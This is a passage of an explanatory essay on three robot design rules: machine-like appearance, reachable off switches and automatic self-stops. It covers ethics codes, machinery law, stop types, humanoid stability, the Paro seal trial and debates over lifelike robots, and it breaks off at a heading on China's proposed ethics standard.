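# Robots That Look Like Machines, Carry Reachable Off Switches and Shut Themselves Down

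## What the three design rules ask for

Factories have traditionally kept robots and people apart with fences and other guards. Robots now also work in hospitals, shops, homes and warehouses, fly overhead and drive on public roads, often near people who have no training in how to handle them. Three design rules recur in the codes and standards that engineers, ethicists and lawmakers have written for such robots, though all three seldom appear together. A robot should look like a machine, and people nearby should be able to stop it. It should also stop itself when conditions go outside the range its makers planned for.

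### The harm behind each rule

The appearance rule is meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a living being. It calls for a machine-like appearance, meaning that the robot's form, voice and movement do not imitate a person or an animal. A robot that imitates either in any of these respects is lifelike. The rule addresses anthropomorphism, people's tendency to ascribe human traits such as feelings or intentions to things. Brookings' *How humans respond to robots* (2014) describes anthropomorphism as often the default response to a robot that moves, and names goal-directed motion as one key to it. When the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people animations of simple shapes, the viewers readily credited moving triangles with character and thought. A rule that covered only looks would therefore miss much of the cause.

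Anthropomorphism does damage only when someone exploits it or when people rely on abilities the robot lacks. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), a set of rules that a British group drafted in 2010, gives the example of a toy robot whose owner has grown attached to it. The manufacturer could then claim that the toy has needs or desires, and the family would pay for them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the group's academics that the greatest moral hazard of robots is their charisma, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, warns that a lifelike form leads people to expect intelligence and emotional understanding far beyond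 what the robot has, which is a serious matter in nursing or childcare.

An off switch is any control that lets a person shut a robot down. The rule requiring one exists so that nobody has to watch a robot do damage without being able to stop it. *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (Riek and Howard, 2014) requires "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026), a set of guidelines for household robots, calls for a simple and reliable shutdown for when the robot malfunctions or the user has had enough of it. Boden and colleagues mention off switches only in passing, when discussing the privacy of a vulnerable person whose care robot records them around the clock.

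The self-stop rule is meant to keep a robot from operating outside its intended setup. That setup is the places, loads, users, weather and connections for which its makers designed it and somebody approved it. For driverless vehicles, it is usually called the operational design domain. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, makes describing the intended use the first of seven steps in assessing a robot's risks. Assessors write down the normal and unusual sequences of work, what workers will do near the robot, how they might misuse it and how much space it may occupy. A robot's movements are predictable only while the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, so the assessment can't be used to predict what the robot will do outside its intended setup.

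To follow the self-stop rule, a designer needs a self-disabling trigger, which is a condition that makes the robot stop itself when the robot or its safety system detects it. Factories have long used simple triggers, such as the limiting devices OSHA describes, which halt all motion at the edge of the space the robot may use and work independently of the robot's program. These devices have only one thing to detect, but "outside the intended setup" is a much looser condition. It may mean a wet floor, a heavier load or a child in a room that only trained staff should enter, and no single sensor can detect all of these.

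### A composite of several documents

Codes written by ethicists and human-robot interaction researchers tend to pair appearance with the off switch. Riek and Howard permit humanoid form only as far as a reasonable design objective needs it, and Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya adopt the maxim that machines shouldn't act like humans, but neither text has a rule about automatic shutdown. Boden and colleagues don't have one either, and their appearance rule is mild, letting a robot give an impression of intelligence as long as people can find out what it really is. Machinery law instead pairs the off switch with automatic shutdown. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), has detailed requirements for hand-operated and automatic stops, but its provisions on controls and guards don't limit what a machine may resemble.

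Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) lists more than twenty sets of principles, some in abridged form. None of the sets from Asimov's fictional laws to the ten principles that Britain's National Health Service issued in February 2019 combines all three rules. The combination therefore draws on separate sources, and the off switch is the part both traditions share.

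### Kinds of stop

A demand for a "kill switch" doesn't specify what the switch should do. Switching a robot off completely means cutting the power to everything, including the sensors and computers. In a software pause, the program stops sending new movement commands, but the motors stay powered and hold the robot in position, so a fault or a stray command could set it moving again. The Machinery Regulation on EUR-Lex allows this kind of stop, which it calls an operational stop, if the machine monitors and maintains it. For a normal stop, the machine must come safely to rest, and then the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) must be cut off.

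An emergency stop is a hand-operated control, usually a red button, that halts hazardous motion and keeps it halted until someone resets the control. An older ABB manual for a factory robot defines it as a condition that overrides all other controls, removes drive power from the motors and stops every moving part. The Regulation on EUR-Lex also requires the control to be easy to identify, see and reach, and to work in every operating mode. Resetting it must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must back up other protective measures, not replace them.

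People press emergency stops for everyday reasons, such as clearing a jam or ending a shift. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes a "normal stop" function intended partly to reduce this misuse. This function should stop the robot safely, for example without letting go of the load.

Sensors or safety logic start a protective stop automatically. Omron's safety manual for the Techman robot arm lists protective stops for excessive joint speed, tool-tip speed and tool-tip force. A guard door that sends a stop command when someone opens it is a similar device. European law requires the machine to stop or not start if a component of such a device breaks or is missing. The self-disabling trigger is the condition that causes a protective stop. A protective stop may also end differently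 from an emergency stop. The Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode resume without human intervention where this creates no hazard, so a robot that halted for a passer-by may drive on once the way is clear.

### The safe state, and why some robots fall over

None of these stops guarantees safety. Engineers want a stop to leave the robot in a safe state, one in which it poses acceptably little danger, and cutting the power does not always do that. It usually does for an arm bolted to a factory floor, because brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it was. But a gripper that needs power to stay closed could still drop its load, so the text on EUR-Lex requires that no moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, should fall when the power or the network connection fails.

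The same procedure can make a humanoid fall. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid is not necessarily safe with its power off and every joint braked, and that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

The reason is mostly geometry. A body at rest stays upright without effort as long as a vertical line through its centre of mass meets the ground inside the area enclosed by its points of support. A cabinet on four wheels satisfies this condition with its motors off, so it is statically stable. If its centre of mass is 50 cm above the floor and its wheels stand 25 cm to either side, it must tilt sideways by about 27 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 25/50) before it falls over. A standing humanoid might have its centre of mass 90 cm up and only 10 cm of foot behind the vertical line, so it would topple backwards at about 6 degrees, even with rigid legs. Real legs have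 joints that fold when the motors lose power, and in mid-stride the line may fall outside the feet altogether.

A robot that must keep its motors working to stay upright is dynamically stable. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots of this kind, which the draft describes as having "actively controlled stability" and which could become unstable without power. The draft covers two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled robots that balance. A robot balancing on two wheels can topple much as a humanoid does, so wheels alone don't guarantee that a robot will stay upright without power. The draft also shows how people put the limits of an intended setup in writing. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover the hazards of freezer work, vertical surfaces, explosive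 atmospheres or loads of molten metal.

The harm a fall can do depends on the robot's weight. In the database that Prather and Keller use, which holds more than 160 humanoid models, the average robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. They warn that after a catastrophic failure, such a robot is likely to fall and trap whatever is underneath, such as a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. A bystander who cuts the power to a walking humanoid may therefore cause the injury the button was meant to prevent. Before shutting off, the robot may have to take another step or shift its weight to reach a stable pose, and those movements can also be hazardous.

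### One robot, all three rules

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It is a cabinet on four wheels with a red button on each side, and it stops when it loses its map or its radio link.

Following the appearance rule, the cabinet has no face, arms or voice. It signals with a lamp and a short tone when it is waiting or when something blocks its way, much as Sienkiewicz and Indurhkya recommend for robots in the home. A drowsy patient has little reason to mistake it for a nurse and ask it for help. The patient may still feel that it "wants" to get past, because it moves towards a goal, as the triangles did.

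Suppose the robot cabinet pins a porter's trolley against a door frame. The porter presses the nearer button, which cuts drive power to the motors, and the brakes hold the cabinet still. Two buttons are better than one because, in a narrow corridor, one side may be against the wall. The button stays in until someone releases it, and the robot moves again only after a separate start command.

The self-stop rule is more complicated to implement. The intended setup might be three floors mapped by the installers, with level corridors, a maximum load and the hospital's own wireless network. As it drives, the robot compares its laser scanner readings with the stored map. If the match becomes too poor, the robot can no longer determine its position, so it stops. For the radio link, the designers use a watchdog timer, which forces a stop unless it regularly receives a signal that all is well. A central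 computer could send that signal every second, and the robot would halt after five seconds without one. If the cause was only a patch of bad reception beside the lifts, the halt is a false trip, an automatic stop when nothing was wrong. European law requires that losing the connection create no hazard. Stopping is one way to meet that requirement, but it is not mandatory.

A cabinet-shaped robot standing still in a corridor is usually safe. If it stops across a fire door or in front of a team rushing a bed to surgery, it is an obstruction, so it matters whether someone can release the brakes and push it aside. A two-legged robot with the same electronics would fall if its motor power were cut, so both its red buttons and its automatic halts would need to be redesigned.

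There are three competing views on how to apply the rules. The first favours plain machines with a switch that anyone can use. The second accepts lifelike robots if they disclose what they are. Engineers, who hold the third, judge any stop by the state it leaves the robot in. People with these views disagree on five questions: whether a machine-like look stops people treating robots as alive; whether the person in danger can reach the switch and will press it; whether a robot can detect that it has left its intended setup; what happens when it stops in the wrong place; and who should be able to stop a robot, given that some people might abuse the power.

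## The case for plain machines that anyone can switch off

People who favour plain machines argue that because a robot is a tool, its makers should let it look like one and fit a switch that anyone nearby can find and use. No single text argues for this whole position. Its parts come from codes that roboticists, ethicists and politicians wrote between 2006 and 2017, and from later defences of those codes. Some of these writers would not accept the full conclusion.

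### The rule on transparent machine nature

The demand that robots look plain rests largely on the fourth of the British *Principles of Robotics*. Two research councils, the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and the AHRC (arts and humanities), held the 2010 meeting that produced the principles. According to Bryson, who took part, officials feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted to publicize how safe robots were. The participants themselves added the demand not to deceive users about what a robot can do, although they knew it would anger some colleagues.

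Boden and colleagues published the rule in two versions. The semi-legal version forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The version for the general public is narrower and requires that "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users". A firm might sell a companion robot that whimpers when its owner leaves the room, but make no further money from the owner's sympathy. That robot would satisfy the public version but arguably break the semi-legal one.

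The commentary explains transparency with an image from *The Wizard of Oz*, saying that people should be able to "lift the curtain" on a robot and perhaps also learn what its makers built it to do. The group wondered whether every robot should carry a visible bar-code, or whether owners should be able to look up a robot's functions in a register. They found the transparency rule the hardest of the five to phrase and left open how to put it into practice.

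Neither device would help the people the rule protects very much. A man with dementia who believes that his care robot misses him won't scan a barcode, and a four-year-old can't search a register. A plain body, if it works at all, would show them that the robot is a machine without their having to look anything up. That is probably the best reason for reading the rule more strictly than its drafters did.

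Bryson defends the rule as a protection against over-investment, such as an owner hiring a house-sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. One objection comes from some roboticists who build machines to relieve loneliness and depression, and who argue that such a machine works only if it deceives. Bryson replies that before there is a trade-off to discuss, they would have to show by experiment that no honest design could engage people's emotions. She thinks this unlikely, because people already respond so strongly to fictional characters and to objects that clearly don't think.

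Her reply also weakens the case for plain design, though. If people grow fond of objects that clearly don't think, a machine-like body won't stop them from growing fond of robots either.

The other objection is that the rule presupposes that robots can never be more than ordinary machines. Bryson answers that people author every robot, whatever it can do, and that this is part of its nature as a machine. If AI one day changed what a machine can be, designers could still comply by making that new nature clear to users. On this reading, the rule requires a robot's appearance to be accurate, which means plain only while robots remain plain tools.

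The principles had some effect on later documents. Boden and colleagues report that BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporates them. In a 2023 note, Bryson describes the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as essentially the same five in a slightly different order. She helped write the British set, so this is a participant's view of its influence. China and 49 other nations signed up to the OECD principles in 2019.

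### The switch in the codes

Riek and Howard are much firmer about the off switch. They wrote their 2014 code for everyone who works in human-robot interaction, including product managers and marketers. Three of its fifteen principles bear on plain machines. Principle (h) requires kill switches and principle (n) limits human form, but both depend on what counts as a reasonable design objective. Principle (m) asks designers to consider carefully that people form attachments to robots and anthropomorphise them.

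Under the code, designers must include an off switch, with an exception, and justify any human shape, but they need only consider people's attachment to the robot. A human shape is easy to justify for a two-legged robot that has to climb the stairs of an ordinary house. It is harder to justify a silicone face on a laundry robot, unless its maker counts appeal to buyers as a design objective, which the code doesn't rule out. Riek and Howard also note that machine-like robots follow their own stereotype of being grey, boxy and masculine, which they trace to Hollywood, so a designer who avoids a human shape still has to choose what the robot will suggest to people.

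The phrase "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" also appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution whose annex contains a model "licence" for designers. The wording is so close to Riek and Howard's that it adds political weight but hardly any independent reasoning. The licence also includes an instruction to make robots "identifiable as robots when interacting with humans". A humanoid with a clear label would meet this requirement, so it is weaker than requiring a machine-like appearance. In the body of the resolution, members asked for special attention to emotional bonds between robots and children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

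The annex's code of conduct was voluntary, and the resolution was a recommendation. Parliament can't introduce legislation, so it asked the European Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics, but the Commission never did. The Commission proposed a general law on AI in 2021, which Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. It also proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. Europe's binding requirements for stop controls are in machinery law.

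Japan's part in this history is easy to overstate, because the evidence for shut-off buttons is an announcement made the year before the draft guidelines, and announced requirements don't always make it into the draft. In May 2006, officials of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry said that planned guidelines for service robots would require manufacturers to install emergency shut-off buttons (The Japan Times, 2006). They also promised ample sensors and soft, lightweight materials, so that robots would seldom run into people and would do little harm if they did. According to *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), a news report, the 2007 draft called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to work out stricter measures. It also defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is.

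### Deception and one-sided attachment

Five separate arguments support these rules. They rest on different premises, so it is possible to accept some and reject the others.

The argument from deception has three premises. Some people, such as young children and adults with dementia, can't reliably tell a display of feeling from real feeling. Companies that design such displays can profit from this mistake. And it is wrong to profit from a mistake that the other person can't correct. It follows that companies shouldn't build such displays into robots for these users. The makers of a robot for a hospital or a shop can't assume that only competent adults will see it.

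How far this argument reaches depends on its premise about profit. A hospital that lends an anxious patient a robot pet for free isn't exploiting anybody. Condemning that robot too requires the view that deceiving a vulnerable person is wrong even when she benefits. Boden and colleagues don't go that far. They count companionship from robot toys, for people who can't keep a pet, among the great promises of robotics.

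One-sided attachment to a robot can harm people without any deception, even if they know that it is a machine. Riek and Howard describe therapy projects in which robots help autistic children or reduce stress among older adults. Patients may become strongly attached to the robot, which the researchers take away when the project ends. The loss can cancel the benefit of the therapy or leave patients worse off than before it began. The argument assumes that only the person is hurt, because the robot feels nothing, and that somebody else decides when the bond ends.

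A plainer robot may not be the answer. Riek and Howard want researchers to plan for the end of a project before it starts, and they leave designers to consider whether a care robot should encourage or discourage bonds. They think bonds are likely where patients have little human company, and they expect some bonding whatever the robot's shape. If they are right, even a care home with the plainest robots would need a plan for when it replaces them.

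### Overtrust and the promise of appearance

Overtrust concerns a robot's abilities rather than its feelings. People judge what a robot can do by how it looks and behaves, so they overestimate a lifelike robot and act on that mistake. Bryson worries that people may also forget abilities a robot does have. A household robot may overhear conversations and learn everyone's timetable, and a family that has come to treat it as a pet may forget that it can pass all of this on. Private details may then end up in a cloud service that hackers can break into.

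Rodney Brooks makes a commercial version of the argument in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*. He has been a roboticist for almost five decades, and his companies have sold robots in large numbers. His first law is that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". Customers won't accept a robot unless it keeps or slightly exceeds that promise.

One of his examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from iRobot, one of his companies. Its flat disc shape lets it turn on the spot without hitting anything new and slip under the overhang of kitchen cabinets. A buyer can see that it can't climb stairs or clean windows, and can tell from the handle that a person can pick it up. The PackBot, a remotely operated military robot from the same company, runs on tracks like a small tank and so looks able to cross rough ground. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster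 in 2011, PackBots drove up stairs covered in rubble and opened doors, and their cameras let workers read pressure and temperature gauges in highly radioactive parts of the plant.

Both robots look like machines, but the law requires only that a robot's looks match its abilities. The PackBot meets that requirement even though its appearance promises much more than the Roomba's. A humanoid could meet it too if it could do roughly what its hands, legs and face suggest, which is a great deal. Brooks also mentions that firms might overpromise anyway, because an impressive body may persuade investors that the abilities will come later. Disappointed customers punish the exaggeration only after they have tried the robot, and by then the firm may already have raised its money. The commercial argument therefore gives makers a motive for honest design, but a regulator could not rely on that motive.

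### Misplaced moral concern

Someone who believes that a robot can suffer may make sacrifices for it. If the robot can't suffer, the sacrifice is wasted, and a person or an animal may go without. This argument assumes that a robot's looks and behaviour encourage the belief, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak and colleagues cite a finding that people facing moral dilemmas were less likely to sacrifice an entity if its description included emotions. In their own conjoint experiment, participants judged artificial beings that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature. According to the summary in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), 1,163 people took part, and four features drove moral consideration: a physical body, behaviour that helps others, autonomous decisions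 and emotional expression. A designer can leave out emotional expression, but every robot has a body and many make some decisions themselves, so a plain design would remove only part of the effect.

*The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes that designers should build artificial entities so that users' emotional reactions fit what the entities can actually do and feel, and their actual moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. Users "overshoot" when they react as though a thing had more moral status than it has. The paper's example is a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that a child needs for emergency dental care.

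If today's robots are only tools, the policy supports plain machines, because no tool should look as if it is in pain. As a further reason, Schwitzgebel and Sebo cite the writer Kate Darling's suggestion that people who get used to ignoring the apparent distress of lifelike machines might become callous towards humans and animals as well. They say this is an empirical question that needs more research.

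For a being with moral status, the same policy rules out a plain look. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a system with the full emotional life of an adult human. A company houses it in a bland box with a text-only interface. The system longs to live, but the user sees only a notice that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, with a choice of yes or no. Even a user who knows that the system is a person might delete it for a trivial reason.

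A robot is harder to deal with when its moral status is uncertain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that emotional alignment assumes someone can judge a system's moral status with reasonable confidence.

 

A design that evokes half the sympathy would be wrong whether or not the machine deserved moral consideration, though less badly wrong than a design at the opposite extreme from the truth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike AI, also describes a companion proposal by Schwitzgebel, the design policy of the excluded middle. Under this policy, developers should, as far as possible, avoid building systems whose moral standing is radically unclear, and make either things that clearly lack consciousness or beings that clearly deserve moral consideration. The overview calls this an ideal and cautions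 that developers may still produce cases nobody can classify.

Designers therefore need good grounds for thinking that a robot is only a tool before they make it look like one. If its status is in doubt, a plain body would hide that doubt from the people who use it. The off switch is less vulnerable to this problem, because an emergency stop halts a robot's motion and normally leaves its memory intact. If the robot might be a person, stopping it this way is much less serious than deleting it.

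### Responsibility for a tool

The remaining argument is about who is responsible for the damage a robot does. Boden and colleagues hold that legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings, even when a robot has learned behaviour that its designers didn't foresee. They suggest a register like the British one for cars, so that an injured person has a named person to approach first. The argument for a plain appearance also assumes that the more a robot resembles a person, the easier it is to blame the robot.

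Bryson thinks people are so eager to identify with machines that they would blame a badly built robot itself, which would suit the firm that built it. She wants robots to be traceable to their owners, just as an empty car that has smashed into a house can be traced through its number plate. She also argues that nobody should build a robot that is psychologically or morally a person, since people own robots and owning a person is wrong. Schwitzgebel's policy allows artificial beings that clearly deserve moral consideration, whereas hers would stop manufacturers from making them.

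The European Parliament's 2017 resolution was less consistent. It held humans responsible "at least at the present stage", but also asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause.

It is unfair to hold people responsible for a machine they can't stop, which is a fairly direct argument for an off switch. But the people held responsible are owners, operators and manufacturers, so this argument doesn't show that passers-by should also be able to switch the machine off.

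### Why anyone should be able to press it, and what a press means

Consent provides a better argument for a public switch. Riek and Howard observe that a nursing-home resident or a guardian can agree to a robot's presence, while a shop customer who has to deal with a robot sales agent often can't meaningfully consent, especially if there is no other way to get served. They conclude that the burden of managing the risk then shifts to the people who make and deploy the robot. An obvious switch would give the customer a way out whether or not they had agreed beforehand, although the code doesn't specify who may use it.

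Brooks gives a broader reason in his second law, which says that robots sharing a space with people must not take away their agency, especially when the robots are failing. He describes driverless cars in San Francisco and Austin, some of which blocked junctions while drivers, pedestrians and police could only wait for a remote operator to notice. None of these people had bought the cars or agreed to their presence. The example supports giving the public some kind of control, but not necessarily a stop button, because the cars had already stopped and people needed a way to move them.

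He ends his essay by saying that most robots require a kill button, but that "if a customer ever feels the need to hit that button", the people who built and sold the robot have failed. A reader might conclude that a good enough robot needs no button.

His own laws support the opposite conclusion. The second is based on the assumption that robots will sometimes fail. According to the third, a technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and every further ten years adds another nine. At 99.9%, a robot that attempts 200 tasks a day fails about once every five days. After another decade, at 99.99%, it fails about once every fifty days. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as a dropped towel. But a hundred robots at 99.9% reliability would have about twenty failures a day, and some of those might injure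 somebody's hand.

The remark is sound as a warning against relying on the button, and safety engineers already follow it. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare ranks protective measures for machines in four steps. Designers first make the machine itself as safe as they can, then add guards and similar safeguards, then add supplementary measures such as emergency stop buttons, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. Like European law, the ministry accepts the button only as a backup, because someone has to act for it to work.

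A red off button doesn't excuse a manufacturer whose robot keeps pinning trolleys against door frames. But the manufacturer can record each press of the button and find out what led to it. Some presses will turn out to be for convenience, and designers can use the rest to work out what to fix.

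## The case for lifelike robots that say what they are

Makers can show that a robot is a machine by giving it a plain body, but they could also print a label on its chest, have it say what it is, or add a screen that shows what it is doing and why. People who favour lifelike robots think these methods can be honest enough, and that giving up faces, limbs and fur would lose much of what makes robots useful around people. *The Aesthetics of Humanoid Robot Design* (Litwack, 2025) quotes the design theorist Don Norman's 2008 summary of the principle: "as long as there is no deception, there is no moral problem".

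Norman attached the condition that people who would rather not deal with a human-like agent should have another choice. A shop where a human-like robot is the only option at the counter fails that condition, however clearly the robot is labelled.

Anyone who defends lifelike robots this way has to show that a lifelike form does something a plain one can't, and that disclosure works on the people who most need it.

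### Faces and gestures that people can read

Anyone working beside a robot needs to guess what it will do next. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, point out that people and animals can communicate with fairly simple signals because each side already has a detailed model of the other. For example, a colleague who glances at a cup before reaching for it shows everyone at the table what they are about to do. A robot with eyes, a neck and arms can use the same signals, which people can understand without a manual.

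Wortham and his co-authors cite experiments that the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and her colleagues published in 2005. Breazeal distinguished deliberate cues, such as a nod, from implicit cues that are part of the behaviour itself, such as the way a robot turns before it moves. People understood the robot better when it gave both kinds. A robot that people understood also caused less conflict when something went wrong in a shared task, so people could recover from the error with less blame. In a separate study of a robotic television assistant, people felt more in control when the assistant behaved more expressively and informally.

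In a 2006 study at an American community hospital, nurses working with robots that lacked such cues kept asking themselves and each other whether the robots were supposed to act as they did, or whether they had done something wrong themselves. They sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. Supporters of plain machines have reason to worry about this too, since a nurse who misreads a robot may stop it needlessly or fail to stop it when she should.

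They reply that a readable robot doesn't need a face. The hospital cabinet gives deliberate cues with its lamp and short tone, and an implicit one in the way its wheels turn. Breazeal's result concerns the kinds of signal a robot gives, so it doesn't show that a machine-like robot would do worse. The feeling of control is even weaker evidence, because a person can feel in control of a robot that won't stop. It is also hard to give a robot eyes that show where it is about to go without making it seem to look back at people.

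### Human bodies for human buildings

Stairs, door handles and ladders are made to fit the human body, so a robot with roughly the same shape can use them without anyone rebuilding the place. In China's electrical substations, for example, wheeled and tracked robots do most of the automated inspection, but they can't reach about 30 percent of the inspection points, according to Tang (2026) in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*. Two-legged humanoids are supposed to inspect the rest, and the Chinese government has proposed technical standards for that job.

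This is a good argument for legs and hands, but not for skin, hair or a smile. A substation robot could do its rounds with a camera on a pole instead of a head. Riek and Howard's code would already allow such a machine. The argument does count against the strictest version of the plain-machine view, which would ban all robots that imitate the human form, including this one.

The advantage of a human shape depends on how well humanoids work and on whether another shape could do the same job. A four-legged robot or a small drone might reach many of the same inspection points. In factories, the advantage is still mostly unrealized. The Shenzhen manufacturer UBTech acknowledged in January 2026 that its latest machines were at best half as efficient as a human worker, according to Clubic's *La Chine veut un bouton pour couper le mode affectif des robots*. Two-legged robots can also fall when the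 power goes off.

### The robot seal and the soft toy

Animal-like robots have a different use: comforting people. The best known is Paro, a robotic baby seal with white fur. It moves its head and flippers and responds to touch and voices. Care homes use it with people who have dementia.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. Those in the second had the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, which made it a soft toy. The third group received only usual care.

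In video recordings, residents with the working seal talked and looked more than those with the soft toy. The seal held their attention better but had no clear advantage over the toy in mood or agitation. Compared with residents given usual care, those with the seal showed more pleasure and less agitation, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between any of the groups.

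The video results need some caution, because viewers can hardly miss which group a person holding a seal is in. The trial also did not compare lifelike robots with machine-like ones, since both seals looked like animals. It measured what movement and responses add to a lifelike body, and they added little besides attention.

Supporters of plain machines can cite the soft toy as support for Bryson's view that honest designs can engage people's emotions, since a furry toy that neither moves nor responds is hardly deceptive. Supporters of Paro can fairly answer that holding the attention of someone with dementia has some value in itself, though this is a smaller claim than people usually make for therapeutic robots. The trial also can't settle whether the comfort was deceptive, because it mainly measured engagement, mood and agitation, which don't show whether residents took the seal for a living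 animal.

### Vulnerable users and deception

The fourth British principle of robotics forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. The rule depends on what counts as deceptive and who counts as vulnerable, but its wording leaves both open. Collins (2017) critiques the principle directly in *Vulnerable users: deceptive robotics*.

Small children and people with dementia are clearly vulnerable, but a retired engineer who has just lost his wife may be more exposed to a charming robot than a child with a large family. He has no diagnosis that would mark him as vulnerable, and he may not have been vulnerable a year earlier. Riek and Howard likewise expect bonds to form where people have little human company. If vulnerability depends on circumstances, a manufacturer can't know when it builds a robot which buyers the principle protects.

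Deception is no easier to define. A nurse may tell a resident every morning that the seal is a robot, and by the afternoon he may be asking what it eats. Nobody has lied to him, but whether the design deceived him depends on whether "deception" covers any false belief that a product predictably causes, or only those that somebody meant to cause.

Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots* that existing principles for robots and AI do not yet fully apply to social robots. They call for principles that address the psychological effects of interacting with these robots.

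An advocate of plain machines can argue that if nobody can tell in advance who is vulnerable, the cautious course is to design every robot as if its user were vulnerable. That would protect the widower, but it would also take the seal away from residents who enjoy it and know what it is. A better definition of vulnerability would not remove the need to choose between these two groups.

### Engaging and transparent at the same time

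The argument that a robot can be honest and still engage people's feelings comes partly from Bryson, who is on the other side of the debate. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, she and two co-authors set out to show that people can become emotionally engaged with a robot whose machine nature is transparent.

The team uses "transparency" to mean much more than a label. Their robots run on a planner called Instinct, which chooses each action from a prepared set of plans and reports the status of every step as it happens. The team wanted to turn those reports into text, moving graphics or speech that ordinary people could follow. Either the robot or a separate device could present them, which gives six combinations to test. For example, a vacuum robot might say "battery low, looking for the charger" as it turned away from a dirty carpet. Its owner would understand why it had left the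 job unfinished and would have no reason to think it was in a bad mood.

In 2016 this was a hypothesis that the team planned to test. They would begin with non-humanoid robots and later run trials in homes or similar places, such as a retirement home. They wanted to find out whether people felt more or less bonded to a robot when they could see how it worked.

Wortham and his colleagues also described how the hypothesis might fail. A person who can see exactly what a robot is going to do has little need to trust it, so trust may matter only where transparency is missing. The usual assumption, by contrast, is that people trust a transparent robot more and therefore get more use from it. Losing the need for trust makes no difference with a drill or a delivery cart, but it might with a companion, because part of the comfort seems to come from the feeling that somebody is there. The researchers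 suggest that people value a companion because it has interests of its own and still chooses their company. A robot that openly exists only to keep someone company has no such interests, so its openness might make it unsuitable as a companion.

They offer television as a counterexample. Everybody knows that a television has no mind, yet having one on in the room provides something like company. People may suspend their disbelief, as they do with a novel, or some unconscious part of them may respond to voices and movement. If either is true, a companion robot could be honest about being a machine and still provide company.

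Supporters of lifelike robots can use this argument, but it may serve their opponents better. If a transparent robot without a human form can engage people, the human form isn't necessary for engagement. Supporters also need evidence that people still understand the machine accurately while it smiles at them, and a programme that started with non-humanoid robots was not going to produce that evidence first.

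### Robots that pass for people

Opposition is stronger when a robot looks almost human. Litwack quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who also helped draft the British principles and thinks it is unethical to build a robot that looks like a person but is hardly smarter than a washing machine. Winfield considers the appearance itself deceptive. On that view, a notice saying "I am a robot" would correct a false impression that the manufacturer could have avoided creating.

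Norman's supporters can reply that people cope with this all the time. Visitors to a wax museum, for example, enjoy the likeness because they know it is wax. The comparison is weaker for a robot at home, because people don't usually live with wax figures for years or confide in them.

Bryson argued in 2022 that if people gave machines the same moral weight as humans, anyone rich enough could manufacture more citizens than there are people, and democracy would mean nothing. Disclosure does little to prevent this, because it corrects mistakes about what a robot is without settling whether robots should have rights. Kate Darling, for example, knows exactly what robots are made of and still thinks some social robots may come to deserve a moral status of their own.

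Litwack, a philosopher and psychotherapist, proposes an international moratorium of one to two years on making and distributing androids that are difficult to tell from human beings. He proposes it because he predicts that such machines will distort people's emotional and moral judgements, but he offers no measurements of this effect. He grants that people would probably anthropomorphise robots less if the machines' nature were made clear, which is most of what defenders of disclosure claim. His moratorium wouldn't cover Paro or a substation humanoid, because nobody would mistake either for a person.

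### China's proposed ethics standard

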